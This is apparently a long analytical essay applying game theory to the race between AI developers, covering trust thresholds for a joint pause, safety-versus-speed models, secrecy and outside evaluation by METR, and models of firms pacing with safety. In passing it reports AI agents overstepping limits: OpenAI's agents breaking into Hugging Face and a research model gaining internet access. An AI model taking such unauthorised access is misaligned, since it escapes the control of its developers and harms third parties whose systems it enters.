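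The game changes when racing alone is worth as much as pausing together. Here, that happens when 1 − 10*p* = 0, so *p* is 10 percent. In general, the crossover is at *W*/(*W* + |*D*|), where *W* is the value of winning and |*D*| is the harm from disaster. Ash had written that deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". The formula gives 50 percent only when the harm from disaster equals the value of winning. If the harm is 99 times the value of winning, the crossover falls to 1 percent.

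The essay treats a ratio of nine to one as conservative and concludes that the heads of the main Western companies are already worried enough for cooperation to be possible. Amodei and Musk have both put the danger at 10 percent or more, and Hassabis has called it "probably non-negligible". The conclusion is a little hasty. With a nine-to-one ratio, 10 percent is exactly the threshold. Their estimates also concern the danger from AI in general, while *p* concerns one winner's system. And nobody knows how much these men value winning. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a person who expects advanced AI to save him from dying of old age might value winning enormously.

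*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) calls the AI race a permanent prisoner's dilemma, but it disagrees with the other side more about *p* than about game theory. It argues that overfishing eventually empties the sea and shrinks the prize for cheating, while a lead in AI compounds and is largely invisible to rivals, and the race may be decided in a single round. The essay does allow for an "escape hatch". The prize for racing is real only if the racer can control what it builds, and if the players came to believe that they could not, the game would begin to turn into a stag hunt. In the example above, that would mean believing that *p* was over 10 percent.

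Katzke and Futerman (2024) reached a similar conclusion about states. They started from the assumptions that usually motivate a race, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Under these assumptions, a race would raise the risks of both war between great powers and losing control of the AI, so they call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

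### How much trust a pause requires

A stag hunt can still end with everybody racing if the developers trust each other too little. The payoffs above show where the trust threshold lies. Call the probability that the rival will pause *q*. If the rival does pause, pausing too saves a developer 10*p* − 1, the loss it would have made by racing alone. If the rival races, pausing costs the developer 1 − *p*, the difference between −9*p* and −1 − 8*p*. Pausing is better when

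*q*(10*p* − 1) > (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to *q* > (1 − *p*)/(9*p*).

The threshold is about 81 percent when *p* is 12 percent, 44 percent when *p* is 20 percent, and 11 percent when *p* is 50 percent. The change at the 10 percent crossover is therefore gradual. Just above it, a joint pause is an equilibrium, but a developer would have to be almost certain that its rival would pause before joining one. The change is also gradual in the RAND model, where the trust threshold is the gain from speed divided by *c*, or two thirds in the example where the gain is 2 and *c* is 3.

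A developer that is frightened of AI may therefore race. Suppose it puts *p* at 20 percent and the chance that its rival will pause at 30 percent. Its expected payoff is then −1.82 from pausing and −1.56 from racing. It would prefer a joint pause to either, but it can't bring one about alone.

More fear lowers the threshold but never brings it to zero. If the rival is certain to race, the benefit of racing too is 1 − *p*. The harm of disaster cancels out because the developer suffers a disaster whichever company causes it. Even when *p* is 50 percent, racing is worth −4.5 and pausing alone −5. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the cancellation effect and concludes that making the shared catastrophe larger does not deter anybody in a race already under way. He contrasts his model with RAND's, which examines the choice before the race begins.

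In the example's terms, Tan sets *q* to zero. The harm of disaster cancels out only if the rival will race regardless, and it counts in full if the rival might stop. So his result is a strong reason to doubt that fear alone will end a race, but it doesn't show that fear makes no difference when rivals could pause together.

Ash stressed how terrible it would be to lose to a rival who had built safe AI in secret. He is right that this matters, because the prospect of a terrible loss makes pausing much riskier when the rival's choice is in doubt. If losing is as bad as disaster, at −9, the trust threshold at a *p* of 20 percent rises from 44 percent to 80 percent. But the algebra confirms the LessWrong essay's reply that this can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, since a developer whose rival has paused is in no danger of losing.

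### When developers would rather race

With these payoffs, both developers prefer a joint pause to a joint race, however small *p* is. This follows from the assumption that losing is as bad as winning is good, which makes a safe race worth 0 on average. If losing is less bad than winning is good, the game can become deadlock.

Suppose losing safely is worth 0. A joint race is then worth (1 − *p*)/2 − 9*p*, which is more than 0 when *p* is below 1/19, or about 5.3 percent. Below that figure, the developers would rather race together than pause together. Between 5.3 and 10 percent they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10 percent they are in a stag hunt. This version may fit companies better than countries. A company that comes second to a domestic rival could still have customers and valuable shares, and its staff would live in a world with safe and powerful AI.

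Deadlock can also arise if a pause does harm in itself. The payoff of a joint pause is 0 in the model because nothing happens, but Amodei has objected to a halt partly because people would lose the benefits of AI. If those lost benefits are worth 0.5, a joint pause has a payoff of −0.5. The developers are then in deadlock when *p* is below about 5.6 percent, and the crossover to a stag hunt rises from 10 to 15 percent. A slowdown that gave up less and made the eventual AI safer would lower the crossover again. The RAND model cannot produce deadlock, since its two countries always save *c* by both going slowly.

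### Changing the assumptions

The example treats the race as a single choice between two equal players who face the same *p*. It also assumes that haste does not affect *p* and that only the winner's AI can do harm. None of these assumptions is quite true of the actual companies.

AI developers choose between safe and unsafe development with every model they train, and their incentives over a whole race can differ from those in a single round. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which each round is a deadlock, where two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of avoiding that loss. Once the total risk passes about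 13 percent, the two would do better if both always played safe, even though unsafe play gives more in every round. Repetition can also support cooperation, because players can punish a rival who stops cooperating.

With more players, the crossover stays at 10 percent, but a company needs more trust in its rivals to justify pausing. If four equal companies decide independently and *p* is 20 percent, a company should pause only if it thinks each of its three rivals is at least about 75 percent likely to pause, compared with 44 percent when it has one rival.

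If the two players are unequal, the crossover again does not change, but the players need different amounts of trust. Suppose one of them would win three races in four. At a *p* of 20 percent, the favourite needs to be 55 percent confident that its rival will pause, and the underdog only 29 percent, because the favourite gives up more by pausing while the other races. If *p* is below 5.3 percent, the favourite would rather race than pause together, so the game is a deadlock for the favourite alone.

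*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds the opposite pattern. In its model of two states, a player that pauses can still win, though with worse odds, and its win causes no disaster. A racer's AI carries a 15 percent risk of disaster. The paper identifies four "worlds". Whatever the other side does, both race in one world and both pause in another. In the third, whether they race or pause depends on trust. In the fourth, the leader pauses for safety while the laggard races to overtake it.

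The disaster in the running example is a loss of 4 on their scale, where winning is 1 and losing is 0. Their formulas give a stag hunt for any disaster with a loss between about 1.6 and 8.9, if the players are equal, the winner takes the whole prize, and technological uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels they chart. The trust threshold is 31 percent, about half the 63 percent in the LessWrong model for the same risk. If one side would win three races in four, it does better to pause even when its rival races, because pausing still leaves it a 40 percent chance of winning.

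The disagreement about leaders is over how much a company gives up by pausing. The leader has the most to lose if a pause forfeits the race, but a lead gives a company room for restraint if a pause is closer to pacing, where development continues more carefully. Anthropic's February policy, which requires a delay only when the company is ahead, makes sense on the second view.

Developers may also disagree about *p*. If one puts it at 5 percent and the other at 20, the first will race whatever the other does, and the second, knowing this, will race too. Each may also trust its own work more than its rival's. Suppose both think their own AI has a 5 percent chance of causing disaster and the other's has a 30 percent chance. Racing alone then looks worth 0.5 to each of them, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the average of the two estimates is well above 10 percent. The crossover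 applies to a developer's estimate of the risk from its own AI.

The assumption that haste leaves *p* unchanged is the hardest to accept, since the whole case for pacing rests on speed making AI more dangerous. Suppose *p* is 5 percent when one developer races alone and can take its time, but 20 percent when two race each other. Racing alone is then worth 0.5, pausing while the rival races −1.4, and racing together −1.8. Each developer now prefers to race if the other pauses and to pause if the other races. Game theorists call this chicken, and its danger is that each side keeps racing in the hope that the other will pause. If the two figures are 15 and 30 percent instead, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Tan's cancellation fails in both cases, because a developer that joins the race raises *p*.

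Much the same happens if the loser's AI can also cause a disaster. If two racing developers each have an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, pausing is better even against a racing rival once *p* exceeds one ninth, or 11.1 percent, so the game is a stag hunt only when *p* is between 10 and 11.1 percent. If the loser's AI is half as likely as the winner's to cause a disaster, that range extends to 22.2 percent. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before any developer had won the race, so it is hard to believe that only the winner's AI matters. However, a winner might be able to contain a rival's AI, as the original model assumes.

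Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, has long argued that restraint may need less self-sacrifice than people suppose. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, notes that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand because almost nobody would gain by eating it. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, adds that although the companies are plainly racing, going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer. The last two variations show that she would be right if a developer believed that its own entry into the race made disaster substantially more likely, even with a rival already racing.

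## Does secrecy make the race more dangerous?

In the last section's games, developers could only race or pause, and each knew how strong the other was. Real developers also choose how careful to be while they race, and they have to guess how far their rivals have got. An influential early model of an AI race suggests that this uncertainty tends to make the race safer, even though a company that overestimates its rivals will hurry for no reason.

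### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which reflects its talent and resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

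A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a rival whose AI is safe gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much the team minds a rival winning. The team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, while a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing less than *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the laggard, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. So the laggard will undercut the leader whenever

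*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*,

which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/*e* and no more, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as *e*.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 and an enmity of 0.8. If the leader starts with complete safety, the laggard can win with a safety level just under 0.6, which is worth far more to it than the 0.2 it would get by losing. The leader responds by cutting its own precautions, and the undercutting continues until the leader's safety level reaches 0.5, which is the capability gap divided by the enmity (0.4/0.8). To win now, the laggard would have to go below 0.1, and losing is already worth 0.1 to it, so it stops. The leader wins, with a 50 percent chance of disaster. If the laggard's capability were 0.7, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.25 and the risk would rise to 75 percent. Two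 equally capable teams would take no precautions.

Enmity covers whatever a team would lose by coming second, so it need not involve dislike. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied reducing it by having firms promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner in the example had to give half its prize to causes, and both firms valued money given to those causes at 60 percent of money they kept, enmity would in effect fall from 0.8 to 0.5 and the leader's safety would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. They also found that firms rarely want to back out of such a promise once they learn each other's capabilities.

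### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with two others in which the teams know less. In all three, a team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability tend to outweigh anything a team can gain by skimping on safety.

In the no-information case, teams don't even know their own capabilities. A team may know its budget and staff, for example, but not how hard AI is to build. If one of two teams cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount *h*, its chance of winning rises by *h*/μ, and winning is worth *es* more to it than losing. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its expected payoff falls by *h*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* is μ/(2*e*).

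When information is private, each team knows only its own capability, and the equilibrium safety level for two teams is *c*/(1 + *e*). Strong teams are careful because they will probably win, and weak teams take more risks.

The table shows the average risk of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 0.8. The private-information figure for μ = 1 comes from the paper's integral because the paper's simplified formula contains an error.

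| Maximum capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 63.0% | 58.7% |
| 2 | 0% | 27.0% | 34.7% |
| 4 | 0% | 6.8% | 18.7% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nobody's strength, including their own. Whether it is safer for them to know only their own strength or everyone's depends on μ and on enmity. With private information, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if the other team is weak too. This quickly becomes unlikely as μ grows. With public information, the winner is reckless whenever the other team is close behind, however strong they both are. Close finishes also become rarer as μ grows, but much more slowly. When μ is small, public information is safer, because a team with a clear lead can see that it has one and take fewer risks.

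More competitors widen the difference in risk between public and private information. If μ is 8, going from two teams to five raises the risk with public information from 9.7 to 21.9 percent, because a rival is more likely to be close behind the leader. With private information, the risk falls from 1.7 to 0.7 percent, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak.

### When luck matters

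These results depend heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. Under that rule, a tiny cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the model but adds luck. The team with the higher score wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead)), where the lead is the difference in scores and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a team wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 percent if *m* is 5 and 98 percent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

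Luck makes the most difference when two teams know that they are exactly level. Cutting safety by a small amount *h* then raises a team's chance of winning by only *mh*/4. Balancing that gain against the added danger, as before, gives a safety level of 2/(*em*), or complete safety if 2/(*em*) is more than 1. With an enmity of 0.8, level teams are completely safe if *m* is 2.5 or less. They choose a safety level of 0.5 if *m* is 5 and 0.125 if *m* is 20, whereas in the original model they choose 0.

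In both models, teams compete less when public information reveals a wide gap between them, and cut corners when it reveals a narrow one. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the harm from narrow gaps outweighs the benefit from wide ones only when the race is decisive enough, since a narrow gap is frightening only if a small lead is likely to decide the winner. In their charted example, with an enmity of 0.9, public information becomes the more dangerous condition once *m* passes 6, where a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 percent of the time. The earlier finding that public information adds danger is correct for the case it covers, a race without luck.

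Emery-Xu and colleagues use two Cold War cases to illustrate how secrecy can affect a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted, without offering proof, about his country's missile production, hoping to convince the United States that it could not win the race and should give up. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Americans built missiles as fast as they could. In 1961 they discovered that they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly showing its real strength. The case of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, shows that revealing progress can also speed up a race. The United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but was in no hurry until the launch in October 1957 showed how far the programme had got. The first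 American satellite followed four months later.

These cases fit the model well, but they don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked one case for each combination of wide or narrow gap and public or private knowledge. They expect decisiveness to be low in a new field and high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one or when developers can forecast their own progress, but it is hard to measure before a race is over. Frontier AI now looks more like the second kind, and the leading companies are close together. If that is right, an accurate public scoreboard could make the companies less careful. A mistaken belief that the race is decisive would have the same effect, because how much a team cuts corners depends on what it thinks a small lead will bring.

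The teams in both models cannot make agreements, which limits what the models imply about coordination. Knowledge can only change how hard a team competes. When agreements are possible, a developer can make its restraint depend on what it sees a rival do. In the last section's example, a developer that put the risk of disaster at 20 percent needed to be 44 percent confident that its rival would pause. Secrecy may make rivals worry less about each other's strength, but it gives them no grounds for confidence that the other will pause. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

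### Hiding carelessness

A company can hide how careless it is as well as how strong it is. *To Regulate or Not* (The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models secrecy about carelessness. Two firms develop AI over many rounds, and in each round they choose to be SAFE or UNSAFE. Their products earn a total of *b* per round, which they split in proportion to their speed. Being safe costs *k*, and an unsafe firm works *v* times as fast as a safe one. With probability *f*, an unsafe firm is found out and earns nothing that round, so a rival that has not been found out receives all of *b*.

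The table gives a firm's payoff for one round, first in general and then for a market worth 4, a safety cost of 1 and an unsafe firm that is three times as fast.

| Firm | Rival | Payoff per round | If *f* is 0 | If *f* is 60% | If *f* is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | SAFE | *b*/2 − *k* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SAFE | UNSAFE | (1 − *f*)*b*/(*v* + 1) + *fb* − *k* | 0 | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| UNSAFE | SAFE | (1 − *f*)*vb*/(*v* + 1) | 3 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
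| UNSAFE | UNSAFE | (1 − *f*²)*b*/2 | 2 | 1.28 | 0.88 |

If nobody ever discovers that a firm is unsafe, it earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. Both firms also earn more when both are unsafe than when both are safe, so each round is a deadlock. Once the chance of discovery passes 50 percent, a firm whose rival is unsafe earns more by being safe, because it will often gain the rival's customers. Between 50 and 67 percent, each firm earns more by doing the opposite of its rival, and the safe firm earns more than the unsafe one. Above 67 percent, a firm earns more by being safe, whatever its rival does.

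Detection has to be quite likely to make any difference in this model, and even then it may not be enough. An unsafe firm that is found out loses its income for that round but still moves faster towards the prize at the end of the race. If the prize is large and close, it can outweigh all the income the firm loses on the way. Bova and colleagues summarise the wider finding by Han and his co-authors, which is that firms often ignore safety norms to beat their rivals unless policy gives them a reason not to.

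Together, the three models suggest that rivals should know a lot about each other's conduct and, in a close and decisive race, less about each other's strength. AI companies have tended to do the reverse. They show their strength when they release a system, but keep the work behind it private.

### What the developers keep to themselves

More of the companies' AI capability has also become private lately. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in November, cites more than two dozen sources who described a dangerous and growing gap between the power of AI and people's control over it. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far stronger than their public ones, according to *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese account of Mills's report. One of these models, a research version of Claude, helped a mathematician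 at Anthropic work out an approach to proving the Riemann hypothesis, which leading mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

Outsiders who see only the released models can misjudge how fast developers are progressing, as well as who is ahead. Mowshowitz (2026) gives an example in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Someone looking only at Anthropic's public models, he writes, could argue that its rate of progress had hardly changed apart from a single jump, but that argument no longer works once the internal models are included.

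METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has taken the fullest outside look at a developer's private progress. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

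Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but it acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

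METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. Competitors and other readers of the public version did not learn how close to two Anthropic thought the figure might be. This mattered because the company's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning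 threshold.

Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of its conduct, which would have covered how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That division is about the closest real equivalent to the *s* in the models, and a rival would want to know it before agreeing to slow down. An outsider might be able to report it as a single percentage, which would reveal much less than a description of Anthropic's training methods.

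Secrecy had been less of an obstacle earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Apart from any the report noted, none of the companies' redactions were important to its conclusions. The report examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, so a company could reveal a good deal without explaining how it improved its models, which was the subject of the November assessment.

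### Proof that helps a rival

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. Evidence that a company is moving quickly often reveals how it does so, and evidence that a method works can be enough to make competitors look for it. The redactions also protect a commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company doesn't publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

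The first model gives a rough idea of when proving a lead does more good than harm. Suppose a leader has a capability of 0.9 and a laggard has 0.3, again with an enmity of 0.8. If each knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If the leader could prove its position without revealing anything else, the laggard would see that it was far behind, and the leader could raise its safety to 0.75. If the laggard learns enough from the proof to raise its capability to 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.625, which is still better than under secrecy. If the laggard reaches 0.5, the leader's safety is back to 0.5, and beyond that point the proof makes a disaster more likely. When the rival starts at 0.5, as in the earlier example, even a proof that reveals nothing else doesn't raise the leader's safety.

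So a company with a large lead can take the risk of proving it, but a company in a close race usually can't. Yet rivals most need evidence in a close race if they are to slow down together. A developer that says it has slowed down may have to open its training runs and unreleased models to inspection to be believed. If it says nothing, its rivals may assume the worst, as the US Air Force did in 1957.

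Outside evaluators can help a company support its claims without publishing the details, because they see the evidence and publish only their conclusions. Anthropic says this is why it admits them. Readers must then rely on the evaluators' reputation, and evaluators depend on the companies for access. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of having the report at all, and he suggested that Congress demand the full version. Even a conclusion published without details can spur a competitor. Anybody at a rival company who read that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before had a new reason to hurry.

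In his November essay, Amodei suggested a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a new model to help build a stronger one. In December, Patel (2026) proposed a more drastic rule in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*: the company would first have to release the model to the public for at least 90 days. Everybody could then see roughly how strong each developer was, and a model too dangerous to release could not be used to help build its successor. But the rule would also give rivals access to each company's best model and show them how close the race was, which is the knowledge Armstrong and colleagues had most reason to fear in a decisive race.

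## When could rivals slow down together without a government?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses a level of safety once and cannot react to the others. Real developers can speed up or slow down at any time, and each sees some of what the others do. Even without a contract or a regulator, rivals might then hold back because each expects that once it speeds up, the others will too.

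Twelve days after Amodei's September essay, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, an analysis of when two firms that care only about profit would slow AI research to a safe pace without government intervention. Their answer depends mainly on how dangerous the race is, and more danger makes it easier for the firms to slow down.

### A race against safety

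In the model, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the sum of its progress so far. Safety, which includes both alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, that neither firm can change. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits for good, can happen only while the leading firm's capability is above the level that safety has reached. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, may grow as the leader gets further ahead of safety, and it continues during a pause until safety catches up. The firm in second place adds nothing to the hazard.

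A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a rate β as its rival's rises. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate *r*. A disaster costs them only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to society would find it easier to hold back.

Suppose the firms start level, with their capability exactly where safety is. If both pace, they advance at speed *g* and run no risk. For every unit of profit they earn at the start, pacing for ever is worth

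1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)).

If both race, their profits grow faster but they get further and further ahead of safety, so a disaster is certain to come eventually. With a constant hazard *h*, racing for ever is worth

1/(*r* − (α − β) + *h*).

The hazard can vary, so Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard as the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it actually is. Comparing the two formulas shows that pacing together is worth more than racing together when the effective hazard is above (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra profit growth the firms get by racing together. A second cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, is the extra profit growth one firm gets by racing when its rival's speed stays the same.

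In the paper's main example, α is 2, β is 1, *r* is 3 and *g* is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The table applies the formulas to three hazard levels.

| Effective hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing only |

Below 0.5, the firms cannot pace forever in equilibrium. A firm that races from a level start never falls behind, whatever its rival does, so racing guarantees it at least the value of a joint race, which is more than it would get from pacing. Because both firms prefer a joint race to joint pacing, this is a deadlock. Inspections would not slow them down, though a law might.

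Above 1.0, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. When its capability is level with safety, the leader gains by holding back for a while, even if it knows its rival never will. Only the leader's capability creates risk, so both firms are safe as long as the leader holds back and stays in front.

Between the cutoffs, each firm may race or pace, depending on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader's capability starts level with safety, and its rival is 0.1 units behind. If the leader slows to safety's speed, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. In that case, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start, so a leader that expects its rival to keep racing will race too.

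If the rival would slow down once it caught up, then by the same formulas slowing down is worth 0.3699 to the leader. The rival would also gain, with a payoff of 0.469 for each unit of its own starting profit instead of 0.345. Both firms would prefer to slow down together, but they may still race. Someone who saw only that they were racing could infer that the firms put the effective hazard at 1.0 or less, but could not tell whether they put it above or below 0.5.

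### Giving up a lead, and starting in time

In this equilibrium, the leader has to make the first sacrifice by waiting while the firm behind races to catch up. The two advance together only after that. Amodei's offer to slow down by no more than the democracies' lead over China would also use up a lead, but in the model the slowdown continues after the lead is gone because the rival joins it.

The firms must also start slowing down before they are too far ahead of safety. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever they are ahead of safety, however far. Two equally advanced firms then do better to pause if safety will catch up within about 0.12 units of time, in which a firm could raise its profits by 28 percent by racing while its rival stood still. If the wait would be longer, they do better to race, even though they would have kept pace with safety forever if they had started level with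 it. So two purely commercial developers could have good reason to keep pace with safety early on but no reason to pause later, when the danger was more obvious.

Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster or firms are more patient about future profits. With a constant hazard, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4, so at a hazard of 0.45 only pacing lasts, where previously only racing did. But when the hazard starts at zero and rises gently with the distance beyond safety, racing remains an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

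### How a threat keeps the peace

Between the two cutoffs, a simple threat can sustain pacing. Each firm keeps pace with safety as long as the other has always done so, and races for ever after any breach. The threat is credible because a firm's best response to a racing rival is to race too. A firm that breaks away gains almost nothing before the other reacts, so in the example it is choosing between a payoff of 0.4 from pacing and 0.345 from racing. Above the upper cutoff, a threat to race for ever would not be credible, but the firms do not need it there.

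This works only if each firm can see at once that the other has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building a model and deploying it. Until the new model is deployed, it is hidden from the rival, earns no profit and creates no risk. A firm can then race in secret during the lag. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm has a lead that the rival can never close.

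The longest lag that pacing can survive depends on the hazard. These figures apply the formula to the running example, assuming the hazard is constant beyond the safe level.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 units of time |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

With a hazard of 0.9 and a lag of 0.61, a firm that cheats earns 36 percent more than it would in a level race, until disaster strikes. That is just enough to make cheating worth as much as pacing. If the lag is longer, each firm does better by cheating, even though both still prefer pacing together to racing together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which did not arise when the firms could see each other.

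The growing gap between the companies' released and unreleased models therefore directly hinders informal cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the lag by tracking unreleased models. The evaluator would have to be fast and precise. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's progress took eleven weeks and was too rough to show a rival whether the company had sped up in the past month.

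In the model, an undeployed system cannot cause a disaster, which makes secret racing look more attractive than it is. But OpenAI's September pause began when a research model gained limited access to the internet. If unreleased systems are dangerous too, a developer that cheats takes on the risk before it earns the profit.

Letting a rival see a firm's progress does more good here than in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, because it also proves that the firm has kept to the agreed speed.

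### When stopping is permanent

An earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies two firms that cannot resume AI development once they stop. Development creates a risk of disaster that disappears once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point in every equilibrium. If firms take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, there is also an equilibrium in which they race until disaster. Until its rival learns that it has stopped, a firm that stops first loses ground and remains exposed to the danger the rival creates.

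In the next version of the model, each firm is unsure whether its rival is a type that never stops, whatever happens. When the firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With more trust, they may stop together or race forever. With still more, a firm would rather stop first than let the race go on indefinitely.

Faster news that a rival has stopped can make it harder for firms to stop together, though still faster news can make it easier again. In the paper's numerical example, a unit of time is how long two racing firms survive on average. Suppose each firm thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other is willing to stop at all. By the paper's formulas, the two can stop together if news of a stop takes an average of two units of time to arrive. If it takes one unit, they can't, because each would rather keep racing until it has proof that the other has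 stopped. If it takes half a unit, stopping first becomes attractive, and the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 59 percent.

Trust as low as ten percent can be enough here because Fudenberg and Koh assume patient firms, for which stopping together is worth about eight and a half times as much as racing for ever. Firms that expected a smaller reward from a joint stop would need more trust. The example still gives a reason to be careful about partial transparency. Monitoring that is good enough to make firms want to wait for proof, but too slow to protect whoever stops first, could prevent a joint stop that they would otherwise have managed.

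### Why one model ends in the "suicide region"

Tan models the last stage of a race, when two developers must each choose whether to deploy AGI now or let the other go first. The value of the prize changes over time, and longer safety research makes success more likely. The first to deploy pays a cost and, if the AI is safe, wins most or all of the prize. If the AI is unsafe, both developers suffer the same disaster.

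Suppose the winner takes the whole prize, worth 10, and the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe. Deploying reduces a player's payoff by 1, and a disaster reduces each player's payoff by 100. Deploying first is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 − 1, or −13. Letting the rival deploy is worth −20, because a player that waits faces the same 20 percent risk and cannot win the prize. A rational player therefore deploys, even though it expects a loss.

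Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the suicide region. In the example, a player wants to go first whenever the prize exceeds 1.25, but deployment is not worth its risk until the prize exceeds 26.25. If the loss in a disaster is 1,000 instead of 100, the second threshold rises to 251.25 while the first stays at 1.25, so the region grows and the greater danger deters no one.

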